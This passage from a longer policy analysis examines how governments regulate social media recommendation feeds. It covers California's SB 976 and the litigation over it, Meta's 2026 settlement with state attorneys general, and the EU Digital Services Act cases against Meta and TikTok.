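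The Media Act also has a simpler rule for voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Ministers can designate an assistant, which must then play a licensed British radio station when a listener asks for it, so anyone can check compliance by requesting a station.

### Measuring an outcome when every screen is different

A rule that leaves the method to the company doesn't go out of date whenever engineers change a weight, and officials don't need to understand the code. But it protects only the company's engineering choices. A streamer ordered to show more Canadian programs has to optimize partly for Canadian programs, so the order is still a goal mandate.

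The regulator also has to choose which outcome to measure. A rule about the catalogue is easy to check but does little if nobody sees the titles, while a rule about viewing holds the company responsible for its customers' tastes. Most prominence rules therefore cover what appears on the screen, which differs for each user on a personalized service.

A streaming service can meet a quota that is averaged across users without reaching new viewers. Suppose a regulator required that 20% of the titles a service displays be Canadian. The service could make 40% of the titles Canadian for the half of its users who already watch them, and show none to the other half. It would meet the target without introducing anyone to Canadian programs. A better rule might require that nine in ten users see at least three different Canadian titles in the top two rows each week. This would be harder to evade, though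 the service could still pick three titles that cost it little and show them to everyone.

Checking compliance with such a rule requires data on how exposure varies between users. The CRTC can demand information on audiences, but not information that could identify an individual. That should be enough, since a company can report how many users saw no Canadian titles in a week without naming them. The figures would still come from the company's own records. Officials could compare them with what the service shows test accounts or with screens recorded by volunteers, but test accounts have no real viewing history and volunteers may not be typical users.

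Even accurate figures would not show what the rule changed, because some users would have seen Canadian titles anyway. In the cable case, the parties could compare channel lists from before and after 1992. A streamer could get a better comparison by leaving a small random group of users on its old ranking. Comparing the groups would show how many people the rule reached, which programs it pushed down, and whether anyone watched the ones it promoted.

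## California's laws on personalized feeds for minors

The 2024 Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, usually called SB 976, was California's first law on feeds. It limits the information about a child that a company may use to decide what to show, whereas a prominence rule adds something to a viewer's screen. Meta, Google and TikTok are asking the federal courts to treat their ranking of posts as protected speech, so the courts must decide whether a company expresses anything when it chooses to maximize engagement.

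### What SB 976 restricts

Under SB 976, a platform may not give an "addictive feed" to someone it knows is under 18 unless a parent has given verifiable consent. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the term covers any feed that recommends, selects or prioritizes users' posts "in whole or in part" based on information about the user or the user's device. The definition does not mention addiction. The law applies to any website or app that offers such a feed as a significant part of its service.

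A feed falls outside the definition if the platform builds it only from certain things:

- information that the platform does not keep tied to the user or device, and that does not draw on past activity
- search terms that the platform does not link to the user
- privacy and accessibility settings, technical details of the device, and signals about whether the user is a minor
- the user's express requests to see, block or reorder particular posts or creators
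- the next item in a creator's existing sequence, if it does not play automatically

Private messages are also exempt, as are services where users interact only to trade or to review products.

Platforms must also let parents limit a child's daily time on a personalized feed and make a feed that doesn't use personal data the child's default. The time limit is one hour until a verified parent changes it. From 1 January 2027, platforms will have to treat every user as a minor unless they have reasonably determined, under the state attorney general's rules, that the user is an adult.

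SB 976 restricts the data a platform may use to predict how minors will respond to a post, but it doesn't dictate the feed's goal or how the ranking score weights those predictions. In a hypothetical example, a 14-year-old has watched hours of skateboarding videos. From that history, the platform estimates a 30% chance that the teenager will like a new skateboarding video and a 10% chance for a celebrity prank. For minors in general, the estimates are 4% and 10%. Without parental consent, the platform may not use the estimates based on the teenager's history, but it may still maximize likes using the cruder estimates for minors in general, which rank the prank first.

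The legislature assumes that children will find a feed easier to stop using if it isn't personalized. That's plausible, since companies personalize feeds to keep people on the app. But a feed of whatever is most popular with teenagers isn't obviously better for an individual teenager.

A limit on data is at least much easier to check than a duty to serve the public. An official could register two accounts as 14-year-olds, have them follow the same people, and play different videos on each. If the two feeds began to differ, the platform would have to explain why. The attorney general also has no say over which posts children see, which leaves little room for the kind of pressure that the FCC put on ABC.

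### What Moody protected and what it left open

The companies rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court protected feeds shaped by a platform's own content standards. Daily Journal's *Is an algorithmic feed speech* notes the comparison with newspapers and parade organizers, which choose what to include in a larger whole. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the expressive activity includes "organizing and presenting the included items" as well as choosing them, which seems to describe ranking.

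In footnote 5, however, Kagan left open whether that protection extends to feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online".

Two separate opinions explored that question further. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked what would follow if an algorithm automatically showed each user whatever it predicted the user would like. She was concerned that software can weaken the link between a human judgment and what appears on the screen. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices who agreed only with the result, argued that a collection of other people's speech is protected only if it is itself expressive. In his view, a chronological list is not expressive, and neither is a platform that works as a "dumb pipe", passing on whatever it receives.

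### The Ninth Circuit's first ruling

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged SB 976 before the feed rules took effect. Judge Edward Davila of the federal district court in San Jose left those rules in place in December 2024, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed on 9 September 2025.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for a unanimous panel that algorithms fall on a spectrum. At one end, an algorithm that promotes the platform's own message is probably protected speech, while at the other, one that merely gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". A court has to know how a feed works to place it on this spectrum. NetChoice had over 100 members but described only three of their platforms' algorithms in any detail, so the panel would not let it bring as-applied claims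 on its members' behalf.

The facial challenge similarly failed because NetChoice had not shown how the law would work across every site it might cover. Nelson raised ESPN.com, chess.com and Airbnb as possible examples, and conceded that current doctrine may make such a showing unrealistic. This requirement makes it harder for companies to stop a law before it takes effect, but it follows from the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody*.

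The courts treated the other parts of SB 976 separately, and several of them did worse than the feed rule.

| Rule for minors' accounts | Result |
|---|---|
| No personalized feed without parental consent | Still in force; the companies have appealed |
| One-hour daily limit on personalized feeds by default | Still in force; the companies have appealed |
| Private account by default | The Ninth Circuit upheld it under intermediate scrutiny |
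| No like counts by default | The Ninth Circuit blocked it under strict scrutiny |
| No notifications at certain hours by default | Davila blocked it, and California did not appeal |
| Annual reports on numbers of minors and consents | Davila blocked it, and California did not appeal |

Only the rule against showing like counts failed in the Ninth Circuit, even though hiding them is a much smaller intrusion than taking away the feed. A like count is a statement of fact, so a ban on showing it prohibits speech with a particular content. The court could not tell whether a ranked list, which makes no such statement, communicates anything.

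### Davila's order of August 2026

Meta, Google and TikTok then filed separate suits describing their own systems. On 5 August 2026, Judge Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the feed rules while the suits continue.

Davila started from the principle that the First Amendment protects expression, so a company must show that its feed expresses something before the state has to justify the law. TikTok said its message was that a video fits the company's values and that the viewer will find it informative or entertaining. YouTube's was that the viewer will find a video interesting and enriching, and Meta's was that users can see their own preferences reflected in its services. Davila read all three as versions of "we think you will find this content interesting".

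In Davila's view, even that judgment was not really the companies' own, because they leave it to models that predict what will keep each user engaged. The resulting feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because that person has watched such videos to the end before, not because its executives have an opinion about cats.

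The companies replied that people make the important decisions, including the decision to have the algorithm maximize engagement. Davila answered that human involvement cannot make a feed expressive if the feed has no message, and that the companies had not shown that choosing engagement as the objective was itself an expressive message. California's lawyers had compared the supposed message to a sentence with a blank in it: we are showing you *blank* because we think you will find it interesting. Davila accepted the comparison and held that editorial judgment lies in filling the blank, which the companies leave to a formula.

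Davila's finding about engagement is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. He ruled on an early record and wrote that further facts could still show the rules to be unconstitutional, so the order leaves open the possibility that choosing an objective is sometimes expressive.

The companies also argued that no one can separate ranking from content moderation, which *Moody* protects. Davila went through each system and found two stages. First, a company gathers eligible posts and applies its written rules. Meta filters out sexual images, for example, and TikTok excludes videos that break its guidelines. Then the company ranks the remaining posts by predicted reactions. People wrote the rules for the first stage, and those rules have what Davila called a "moral valence" (for example, that hate speech is bad) that the ranking stage lacks.

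SB 976 affects only the second stage. It doesn't force a platform to carry any post or stop it from removing one, so Davila saw little resemblance to *Tornillo*, the case about a newspaper's duty to print replies. When Meta pointed out that *Moody* had discussed Facebook's main feed, Davila answered that a feed is not expressive as a whole just because it involves some moderation.

The companies had a better precedent for their complaint about data in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting drug companies' use of doctors' prescribing records, which sales representatives used to tailor their pitches. Davila distinguished the case because a sales pitch is plainly speech, and the records only made it more persuasive, whereas a feed has no pitch of its own. That answer depends entirely on the mirror argument. A stronger distinction is that Vermont's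 law singled out marketing, while SB 976 applies regardless of what the posts are about.

Because the companies failed at the first step, Davila applied neither intermediate nor strict scrutiny, so California did not have to prove that personalized feeds harm children or that requiring parental consent would help. The legislature had cited findings that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and more than a third do so almost constantly, along with a Surgeon General's report linking social media use to poor sleep and depression. Those figures are much better evidence of heavy use than of harm caused by personalization.

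California may have to fill that gap if the Ninth Circuit decides that the feeds are expressive, but such a ruling would not automatically invalidate the law. In 2025 the panel held that SB 976 as a whole is content-neutral, though it called one exemption a close question. The feed rules would therefore probably face intermediate scrutiny, which the rule on private accounts survived.

### Is a feed only a mirror?

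Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that much moderation happens in ranking. Meta and YouTube leave some posts up but recommend them less, under written policies about what they do not want to amplify. Davila observed that a recommender may promote self-harm posts that the company's own rules condemn, and took this as a sign that moderation and ranking are different things. Masnick thinks this shows the opposite, because engineers fix such a failure by changing the ranker.

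Masnick is right about the engineering, as X's negative weights for predicted blocks and reports show. But SB 976 does not prevent a platform from demoting borderline posts for everyone, since that requires information only about the post. So the objection weakens Davila's reasoning more than it weakens the case for the law.

The idea of a moral valence is harder to defend. As Masnick points out, publishers of tabloids and pulp fiction choose whatever will excite their customers, and the First Amendment still protects them. The 2011 decision on violent video games that Davila cited affirms that the Constitution protects moral judgments about art, but it does not deny protection to other judgments about art.

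Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, makes the related argument that footnote 5, which concerns feeds that respond "solely" to behavior, does not describe real feeds. Kagan also wrote that the platforms' written standards "show up" in Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds, so those feeds combine judgments about content with predictions about users. This seems the better reading of *Moody*, but the companies still face the problem that SB 976 restricts only the part of this combination that uses personal data.

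The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that filed a brief with 18 scholars, defends the ruling. According to EPIC (2026), maximizing engagement is "content-agnostic", unlike removing hate speech. EPIC and the scholars argued in the brief that such choices "are designed to evaluate users, not messages". A tabloid editor, by contrast, has read the headline and can explain why it will sell. The brief somewhat overstates the point, because recommenders often analyze what is in a post, but they do so to predict users' reactions.

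Calling the feed a mirror also leaves out the company's choice of how much weight to give each of a user's reactions. In the earlier example with two items, the same user with the same history sees A first under one formula and B first under another. X once counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a like, and it set that ratio itself rather than deriving it from users' behavior. YouTube told the court that it optimizes for long-term satisfaction, which is a different choice from maximizing watch time.

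A company can make a consequential choice without expressing anything, though. A supermarket that puts sweets by the till has chosen what to promote, but few people would call that a message. The message the companies say their feeds express is barely more specific than the supermarket's. Their case would be stronger if they could show that their weights reflect a view of what is worth watching, and that this view differs between companies. But Meta's expert described its prediction models as similar to those across the industry.

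The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, emphasizes teenagers' own rights. In a Ninth Circuit brief filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation, EFF argues that SB 976 deprives young people of a tool for finding other users' speech (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). Davila had rejected the companies' version of this argument because minors can still search for any post.

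Search is a poor substitute for recommendations when YouTube holds 20 billion videos and the user doesn't know the right one exists. A teenager may find an unknown musician, or other people with the same illness, only because a platform suggested them. Parents can restore those suggestions by consenting, but that doesn't help a teenager who wants to read about something the parents disapprove of. That teenager would still be worse off even if every company's own claim failed.

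### Could a state require ranking for civility?

A state might rely on Davila's reasoning to pass a much more ambitious law, one that orders platforms to rank for civility or accuracy instead of engagement. It could argue that a feed that pursues engagement expresses nothing. But the new feed would convey the message that civil or accurate posts deserve more attention, and requiring that message might make the law unconstitutional.

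An order to rank posts by civility would very likely fail because it requires judging what each post says. The people who wrote the demoted posts and those who would have read them have First Amendment rights, whether or not the feed is the platform's own expression. A court would treat the rule as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The rule would also conflict with the platforms' own standards on abuse and misinformation, which *Moody* protects. Davila upheld SB 976 partly because it requires no specific message and leaves those standards alone, and neither would be true of a civility rule.

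But the ruling weakens one of the defenses, compelled speech. A company making that claim has to show that the rule interferes with its own message. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let the government require universities that take federal money to admit military recruiters to their law schools, because a school is not speaking when it hosts job interviews. If courts decide that a platform isn't speaking when it ranks posts, the platform will have a weaker objection than a newspaper would to a government order about ranking. The objection would then have to come from users, who often can't tell that a post has been moved down.

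Masnick asks readers whether they want the Trump administration to dictate recommendations, and warns that the same reasoning would apply to search engines. SB 976 exempts search, but a legislature could repeal that exemption. The warning goes too far in suggesting that nothing else would restrain the government, since rules against favoring particular content would still apply. But it is a fair criticism of a ruling that treats ranking as a mere mechanism and leaves unclear who could object if officials took it over.

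The ruling could also reward companies for adding values such as civility to their formulas. If a platform gave some weight to civility for every user, its feed would no longer respond solely to users' behavior. Nelson wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it implements "human editorial directions". A platform that optimized only for engagement would therefore have less protection from regulation than one that had voluntarily adopted a public-spirited goal. Davila limited this effect by holding that a little moderation does not protect the whole feed, but he did not say how much would be enough.

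A state could order platforms to give weight to users' answers when a survey asks whether a post was worth their time, and this type of goal mandate fits Davila's reasoning surprisingly well. It would change the feed's objective, and in the two-item example that change put B ahead of A. But the order would favor no subject or viewpoint, and the feed would still reflect users' preferences, as stated in surveys instead of revealed by clicks. The state would have to explain why it trusted surveys more, and the companies would say that it had replaced their judgment with its own. Still, such a rule has a far better chance in court than one about civility or accuracy.

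### New York, Arkansas and Philadelphia

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, defines an addictive feed in nearly the same way as SB 976 and likewise requires parental consent. It has no one-hour default, and it takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general finalizes the rules she proposed in September 2025. The Ninth Circuit's decision will not bind courts in New York, but New York led a brief supporting California in NetChoice's appeal for 24 states and the District of Columbia. The group included Texas and Arkansas, so support for these laws crosses party lines.

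Arkansas chose to regulate outcomes with a 2025 law that forbids platforms to use a design, algorithm or feature that they know or should know causes a user to buy illegal drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. That comes closer to what legislators care about than a rule on data does. But while an engineer can establish whether a feed uses a child's watch history, nobody can establish in advance which user it will make ill. A federal judge temporarily blocked the law within a year. The Ninth Circuit had recognized the same problem when it rejected NetChoice's claim that SB 976 was vague. Nelson wrote that a simple ban on "addictive" algorithms might be too vague, but that California had defined the term without relying on the idea of addiction.

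In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's video recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230's protection for users' posts did not cover them. The case concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that, according to her mother's lawsuit, TikTok had recommended to her.

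The Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, ruled against TikTok because it considered the app's recommendations speech, while the court in San Jose ruled against TikTok because it decided they weren't speech. The courts were answering different legal questions, and the Third Circuit had only the mother's allegations about how the algorithm worked. But it's hard to see how both could be right about a feed that mainly predicts what a user will watch. A company that wants its ranking treated as speech has to accept that it may be held liable for that speech.

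### AB 1709 and the appeals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second California law, AB 1709, in 2026, while the courts were still reviewing the first. It bars platforms from offering addictive design features, including personalized feeds, to users under 16. EPIC (2026) reports that the bill began as a complete ban on social media for young people and that EPIC worked with legislators to narrow it. EPIC considers the final version easier to defend in court because it still lets children use the platforms.

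AB 1709 may be harder to defend than SB 976. EPIC describes it as a prohibition and mentions no exception for parental consent. The Ninth Circuit stressed in 2025 that families who did not share California's concerns could opt out of SB 976's restrictions. If parents can't opt out of AB 1709, a court that regarded feeds as expressive would find a heavier burden on speech.

Meta, Google and TikTok sued over AB 1709 on 4 November 2026. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* says the suits mostly repeat arguments that Davila rejected. The suits do invoke Section 230 as well as the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. The two claims are compatible, since Congress could have meant to protect a publisher's judgment about other people's posts. But the more the companies insist that a feed is their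 own message, the easier it becomes for a court to follow *Anderson* and deny them Section 230's protection.

The appeal over SB 976 will probably decide much of the fight over AB 1709. On 21 August Davila refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal, finding that the companies had not shown that compliance would irreparably harm them, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). On 10 September the companies pressed the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). California filed its reply on 6 October. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called personalized feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children, a claim California has not yet had to prove.

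No decision on the appeal was publicly known by early December 2026. Unless a court intervenes, platforms must determine which users are minors starting 1 January 2027.

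## The 2026 settlement between Meta and the states

On 26 August 2026, three weeks after Judge Davila refused to block California's feed rules, Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers in almost every state. Meta accepted the changes to end a lawsuit in which the states argued that the apps' design violated existing consumer protection laws, not because a new statute required them.

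### Suing over design instead of posts

Section 230 blocks most claims against platforms for hosting harmful content, so plaintiffs developed a theory that doesn't depend on what users post. In product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for an unreasonably dangerous design, usually when a safer one was feasible. The plaintiffs argue that endless scrolling, autoplay, late-night notifications and public like counts, all built by the company rather than its users, keep children using an app compulsively, whatever they are watching.

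State attorneys general can make a similar argument without calling an app a defective product, under state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes three kinds of claim in the states' case: that Meta misled the public about the risks, used features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. Only the claim about compulsive use depends on the argument about the app's design.

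The Ninth Circuit accepted the basic idea in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing Snap as the filter's designer, not as the publisher of anyone's posts.

A ranking formula is harder to fit into this theory because its purpose is to choose among users' posts. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland assessed the disputed features one by one in related lawsuits by young users. She allowed design-defect claims over weak parental controls and age checks, but ruled that Section 230 barred such claims over algorithms that promote addictive use and over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks.

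Meta also tried to have the states' whole case dismissed under Section 230. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled that it did not yet have jurisdiction to hear Meta's appeal, so the case went to trial with the Section 230 question unresolved.

### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. Investigators had created fake profiles and documented the sexual solicitations the profiles received and how Meta responded, according to iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like*. The state had asked for $2 billion, Reason (2026) reported. A judge then considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, and in August the case led to a judgment of nearly $1 billion. The judge also ordered some design changes.

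In the same month, a Los Angeles jury found against both Meta and Google in a lawsuit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The case tested the design theory more directly than the New Mexico verdict, which largely concerned Meta's failure to protect children from predators. The two verdicts showed Meta that juries could be persuaded, but whether the theory is sound in law is a question for appeals courts.

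The states' own trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties. Meta had warned that the litigation as a whole could expose it to up to $1.4 trillion. Meta settled in the trial's second week, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified.

### What Meta agreed to

The settlement is a consent judgment, which means a court enters it as its own order. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, of which about $12 billion does not depend on what other companies do. The $18 billion figure in many news reports includes a separate agreement with Texas, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. New Mexico had its own case, and Florida's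 attorney general stayed out because he thought the terms were too weak, according to *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

The table draws on summaries by Meta, *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), and the California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

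| Subject | Rule for users under 18 | Effect on how the feed ranks posts |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit | None |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | None |
| Notifications | Muted overnight and during school hours by default | None |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | None |
| Face filters | No cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup effects | None |
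| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require this | None |
| Non-personalized feed | Teenagers can choose it, and parents can require it | Chronological order replaces ranking for those who use it |
| Unsuitable posts | Meta must maintain and improve its existing restrictions | Teenagers see fewer of certain posts, but the objective stays the same |

Private messages are exempt from the daily limit and the night block. Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy.

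Most of these duties are easy to define and check. The states and Meta will jointly choose an independent auditor, who can examine Meta's systems, raw data and internal documents and report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness, though the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. The public will probably not see the audit reports, because the states must keep them confidential. The audits last five years, while most of the duties last ten.

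### Features and the engine

The settlement does not set the objective of Meta's feeds or the weights in their ranking scores, and it does not limit the behavioral data that Meta uses to predict teenagers' reactions. For example, Meta will hide like counts from teenagers, but it can still rank posts by how likely a teenager is to like them.

The restrictions on unsuitable posts come closest to regulating how posts are ranked, because a company can comply by showing some posts less often. In June 2026 Gizmodo reported that Meta was already testing ways to stop teenagers from seeing too many posts in a row about nutrition, weightlifting or anxiety. A rule like that changes the order of a feed, but the software still ranks everything else for engagement.

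The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group that campaigns against targeted advertising, made this criticism on the day of the settlement. Its *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so designs that hold their attention are an intended part of its business model. The group calculates that the payments equal about ten days of Meta's profit per year for ten years.

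The charge is correct about the ranking. A two-hour limit caps total time, but a teenager can still make many short visits within it, and Instagram's tuning software would still favor ranking weights that produce those visits. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and the first witness at the trial, compared the limit to allowing children only two hours of cigarettes a day. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Béjar wants Meta to address how its recommendations affect teenagers.

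But the criticism understates what limits on features can do. If a teenager would otherwise spend four hours a day on Instagram, a limit that only a parent can lift halves that time, whatever the formula maximizes. The limit's main weakness is that it depends on Meta identifying the user as a teenager, and Meta has a commercial interest in how it classifies users. The Center itself welcomed the time limits and the night block as protections children should have had years ago.

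The only term that removes the engagement objective altogether is a choice duty, which requires Meta to offer a non-personalized feed as an option. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, of New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights, called this a missed opportunity in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). Few people change their default settings, and the option covers only the home feed. Rosenblat also doubts that a chronological feed is the right alternative, since users tend to dislike it, and would have preferred one that teenagers could shape by choosing topics and people. The settlement is also weaker than SB 976, which makes a non-personalized feed the default.

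EPIC's model law would go further. By default, a platform could shape any user's feed only with data that reflects the user's express preferences, such as the accounts and topics they have chosen. Only adults could opt in to a feed based on their behavior. This rule would remove much of the data Meta needs to predict an individual's reactions, and an auditor could check which data the ranking models receive.

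It would still restrict the inputs without changing the objective. A platform could rank the posts on a user's chosen topics by how well they hold people's attention in general. The Center for Digital Democracy similarly argues that advertising systems increasingly rely on predictions about groups instead of stored records about one child, so rules on data can miss them. To change the objective, the states would have had to ask for something like optimizing teenagers' feeds for survey answers instead of visits. With its access to Meta's systems, the auditor could have verified even that term fairly easily.

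### Terms that no legislature passed

Under the settlement, Meta will hide like counts from minors by default. California had tried to require this by law in SB 976, but the Ninth Circuit blocked that rule.

Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, calls the settlement jawboning, in which officials pressure a company into restricting speech that the government could not restrict directly. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use state power to punish or suppress views they dislike. Kosseff argues that a company does not really agree voluntarily when a lawsuit threatens its existence, and that Meta should not be able to waive its users' rights. He is particularly concerned about the content terms, which cover subjects such as gambling and "risky stunts" and could keep teenagers from useful information about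 drugs or eating disorders.

The comparison with *Vullo* is only partly convincing. In that case, a regulator allegedly threatened insurers for doing business with a group whose politics she opposed. The states sued Meta under laws that apply to every business, relied on the company's own internal research, and had to prove their claims to a jury. This procedure is much fairer than a warning on a podcast. Meta could also have made all of these changes voluntarily without violating anyone's rights.

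Kosseff's point about users is stronger. Kate Ruane, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Jackson that even users whom the settlement censors may have no legal way to challenge it. She described it as a consensual agreement between private parties, although 47 states were on one side. The settlement also affects adults, because Meta can't identify teenagers without collecting information about everyone, which makes anonymous use harder.

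Judge Gonzalez Rogers reviewed the terms, but only lightly. According to Meta and the states' *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), a consent judgment must be fair, reasonable and equitable, and must not violate the law or public policy. Its argument that this judgment met that test is about a page long, cites more than two years of negotiation by experienced lawyers, and doesn't mention the First Amendment. Both sides asked for approval, so nobody was there to argue against it, and the judge entered the judgment the same day.

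The attorneys general have some democratic authority. Voters elect most of them, they came from both parties, and legislatures wrote the consumer protection laws they enforced. But no legislature chose the two-hour limit or held a hearing where teenagers and parents could object to it. New Mexico's officials seem to recognize the difference, because the state's Department of Justice won in court but now recommends that the legislature write age verification into law instead of relying on a court order.

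### Paying states to bind competitors

Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion, including Texas's share, until YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and pay a matching amount. Half of the money depends on YouTube and half on TikTok. If they agree, Meta's own daily limit will fall to one hour and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

Meta's reason is that teenagers who reach the limit on one app move to another. The FCC made a similar argument for a uniform children's quota, and it is a good argument for a general law. But here the states gain billions of dollars if they get two particular companies to agree to terms, whatever the merits of the case against either. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a corporation paying state officials a bounty to impose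 specific rules on its competitors. An attorney general should decide whether to sue YouTube based on the evidence against it, but this money gives every participating state another reason to sue.

TikTok settled with Alabama about a month after Meta's deal. It accepted similar changes, some in identical language, and agreed to pay $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million more if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Alabama therefore has a financial interest in whether other states settle. The deal covers only one state, and its payment is far below the amount that would release Meta's money. No comparable settlement by YouTube was publicly known by early December 2026.

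Meta's deadlines run from 27 August, when the judgment took effect, according to PPC Land (2026). The non-personalized feed is due by 27 December 2026 and the time limits by 27 February 2027. Neither was publicly known to have launched by early December. Some of the other duties, such as private accounts by default, only require Meta to keep protections it already had. Thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts continue. An appeal in one of them, or in New Mexico, could still produce the ruling on Section 230 and the First Amendment that the settlement avoided.

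## Feed rules in the European Union and China

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, has required Meta to offer feeds without profiling since August 2023. Meta promised American states something similar three years later. China's rules on recommender systems, which took effect in 2022, go much further by naming values that a feed must promote. Neither the EU nor China has a First Amendment, so their regulators can try rules that an American court might well block.

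### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the DSA requires all but the smallest platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms of service, and to explain which criteria matter most and why. It doesn't require them to publish weights, so a platform can truthfully say that it considers how likely a user is to comment without revealing that it counts a comment fifteen times as much as a like.

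Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties. Under Article 34, the companies that run them must assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to children, elections, fundamental rights, and physical and mental well-being, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce these risks. The law lists adapting the recommender system as a possible measure, but the company initially chooses which measures to take. Independent auditors check their compliance each year.

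Articles 34 and 35 therefore impose process duties, so a platform may still maximize watch time if it identifies and adequately addresses the resulting risks. Article 38 gives users a choice by requiring these large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling.

Article 28 adds a duty to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for children. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained this duty in guidelines published in July 2025. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the guidelines were the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit input, such as survey answers and stated preferences. The guidelines aren't binding, but the distinction has since become central to the Commission's case against TikTok.

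### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Facebook and Instagram had the alternative feed that Article 38 requires, but users had trouble finding it, and the profiled feed came back when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta.

The court held that a choice that keeps resetting defeats the DSA's purpose of giving users real control, and that the design was a prohibited "dark pattern", an interface that steers people away from what they want. It gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to reach and to preserve each Dutch user's choice. Failing to comply would cost Meta €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission, rather than national courts, should decide such questions.

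Anyone with a phone could check whether Meta was complying, and a private group obtained a court order without waiting for a regulator. But the ruling did not change the default feed. It helps people who already want to leave the profiled feed, and experience with cable switches suggests there may be few of them.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. On 6 February 2026, it published preliminary findings on addictive design, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender system. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out two failures, which correspond to the two process duties.

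According to the Commission, TikTok's risk assessment was poor because it disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission also said TikTok did too little to reduce the risks. Users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders, and parents needed time and skill to use its parental controls.

The Commission then said that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service. Its examples were disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommender system. An inspector could check the first two on a phone. The third was too vague to check, because the Commission did not say what the recommender should do differently.

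TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

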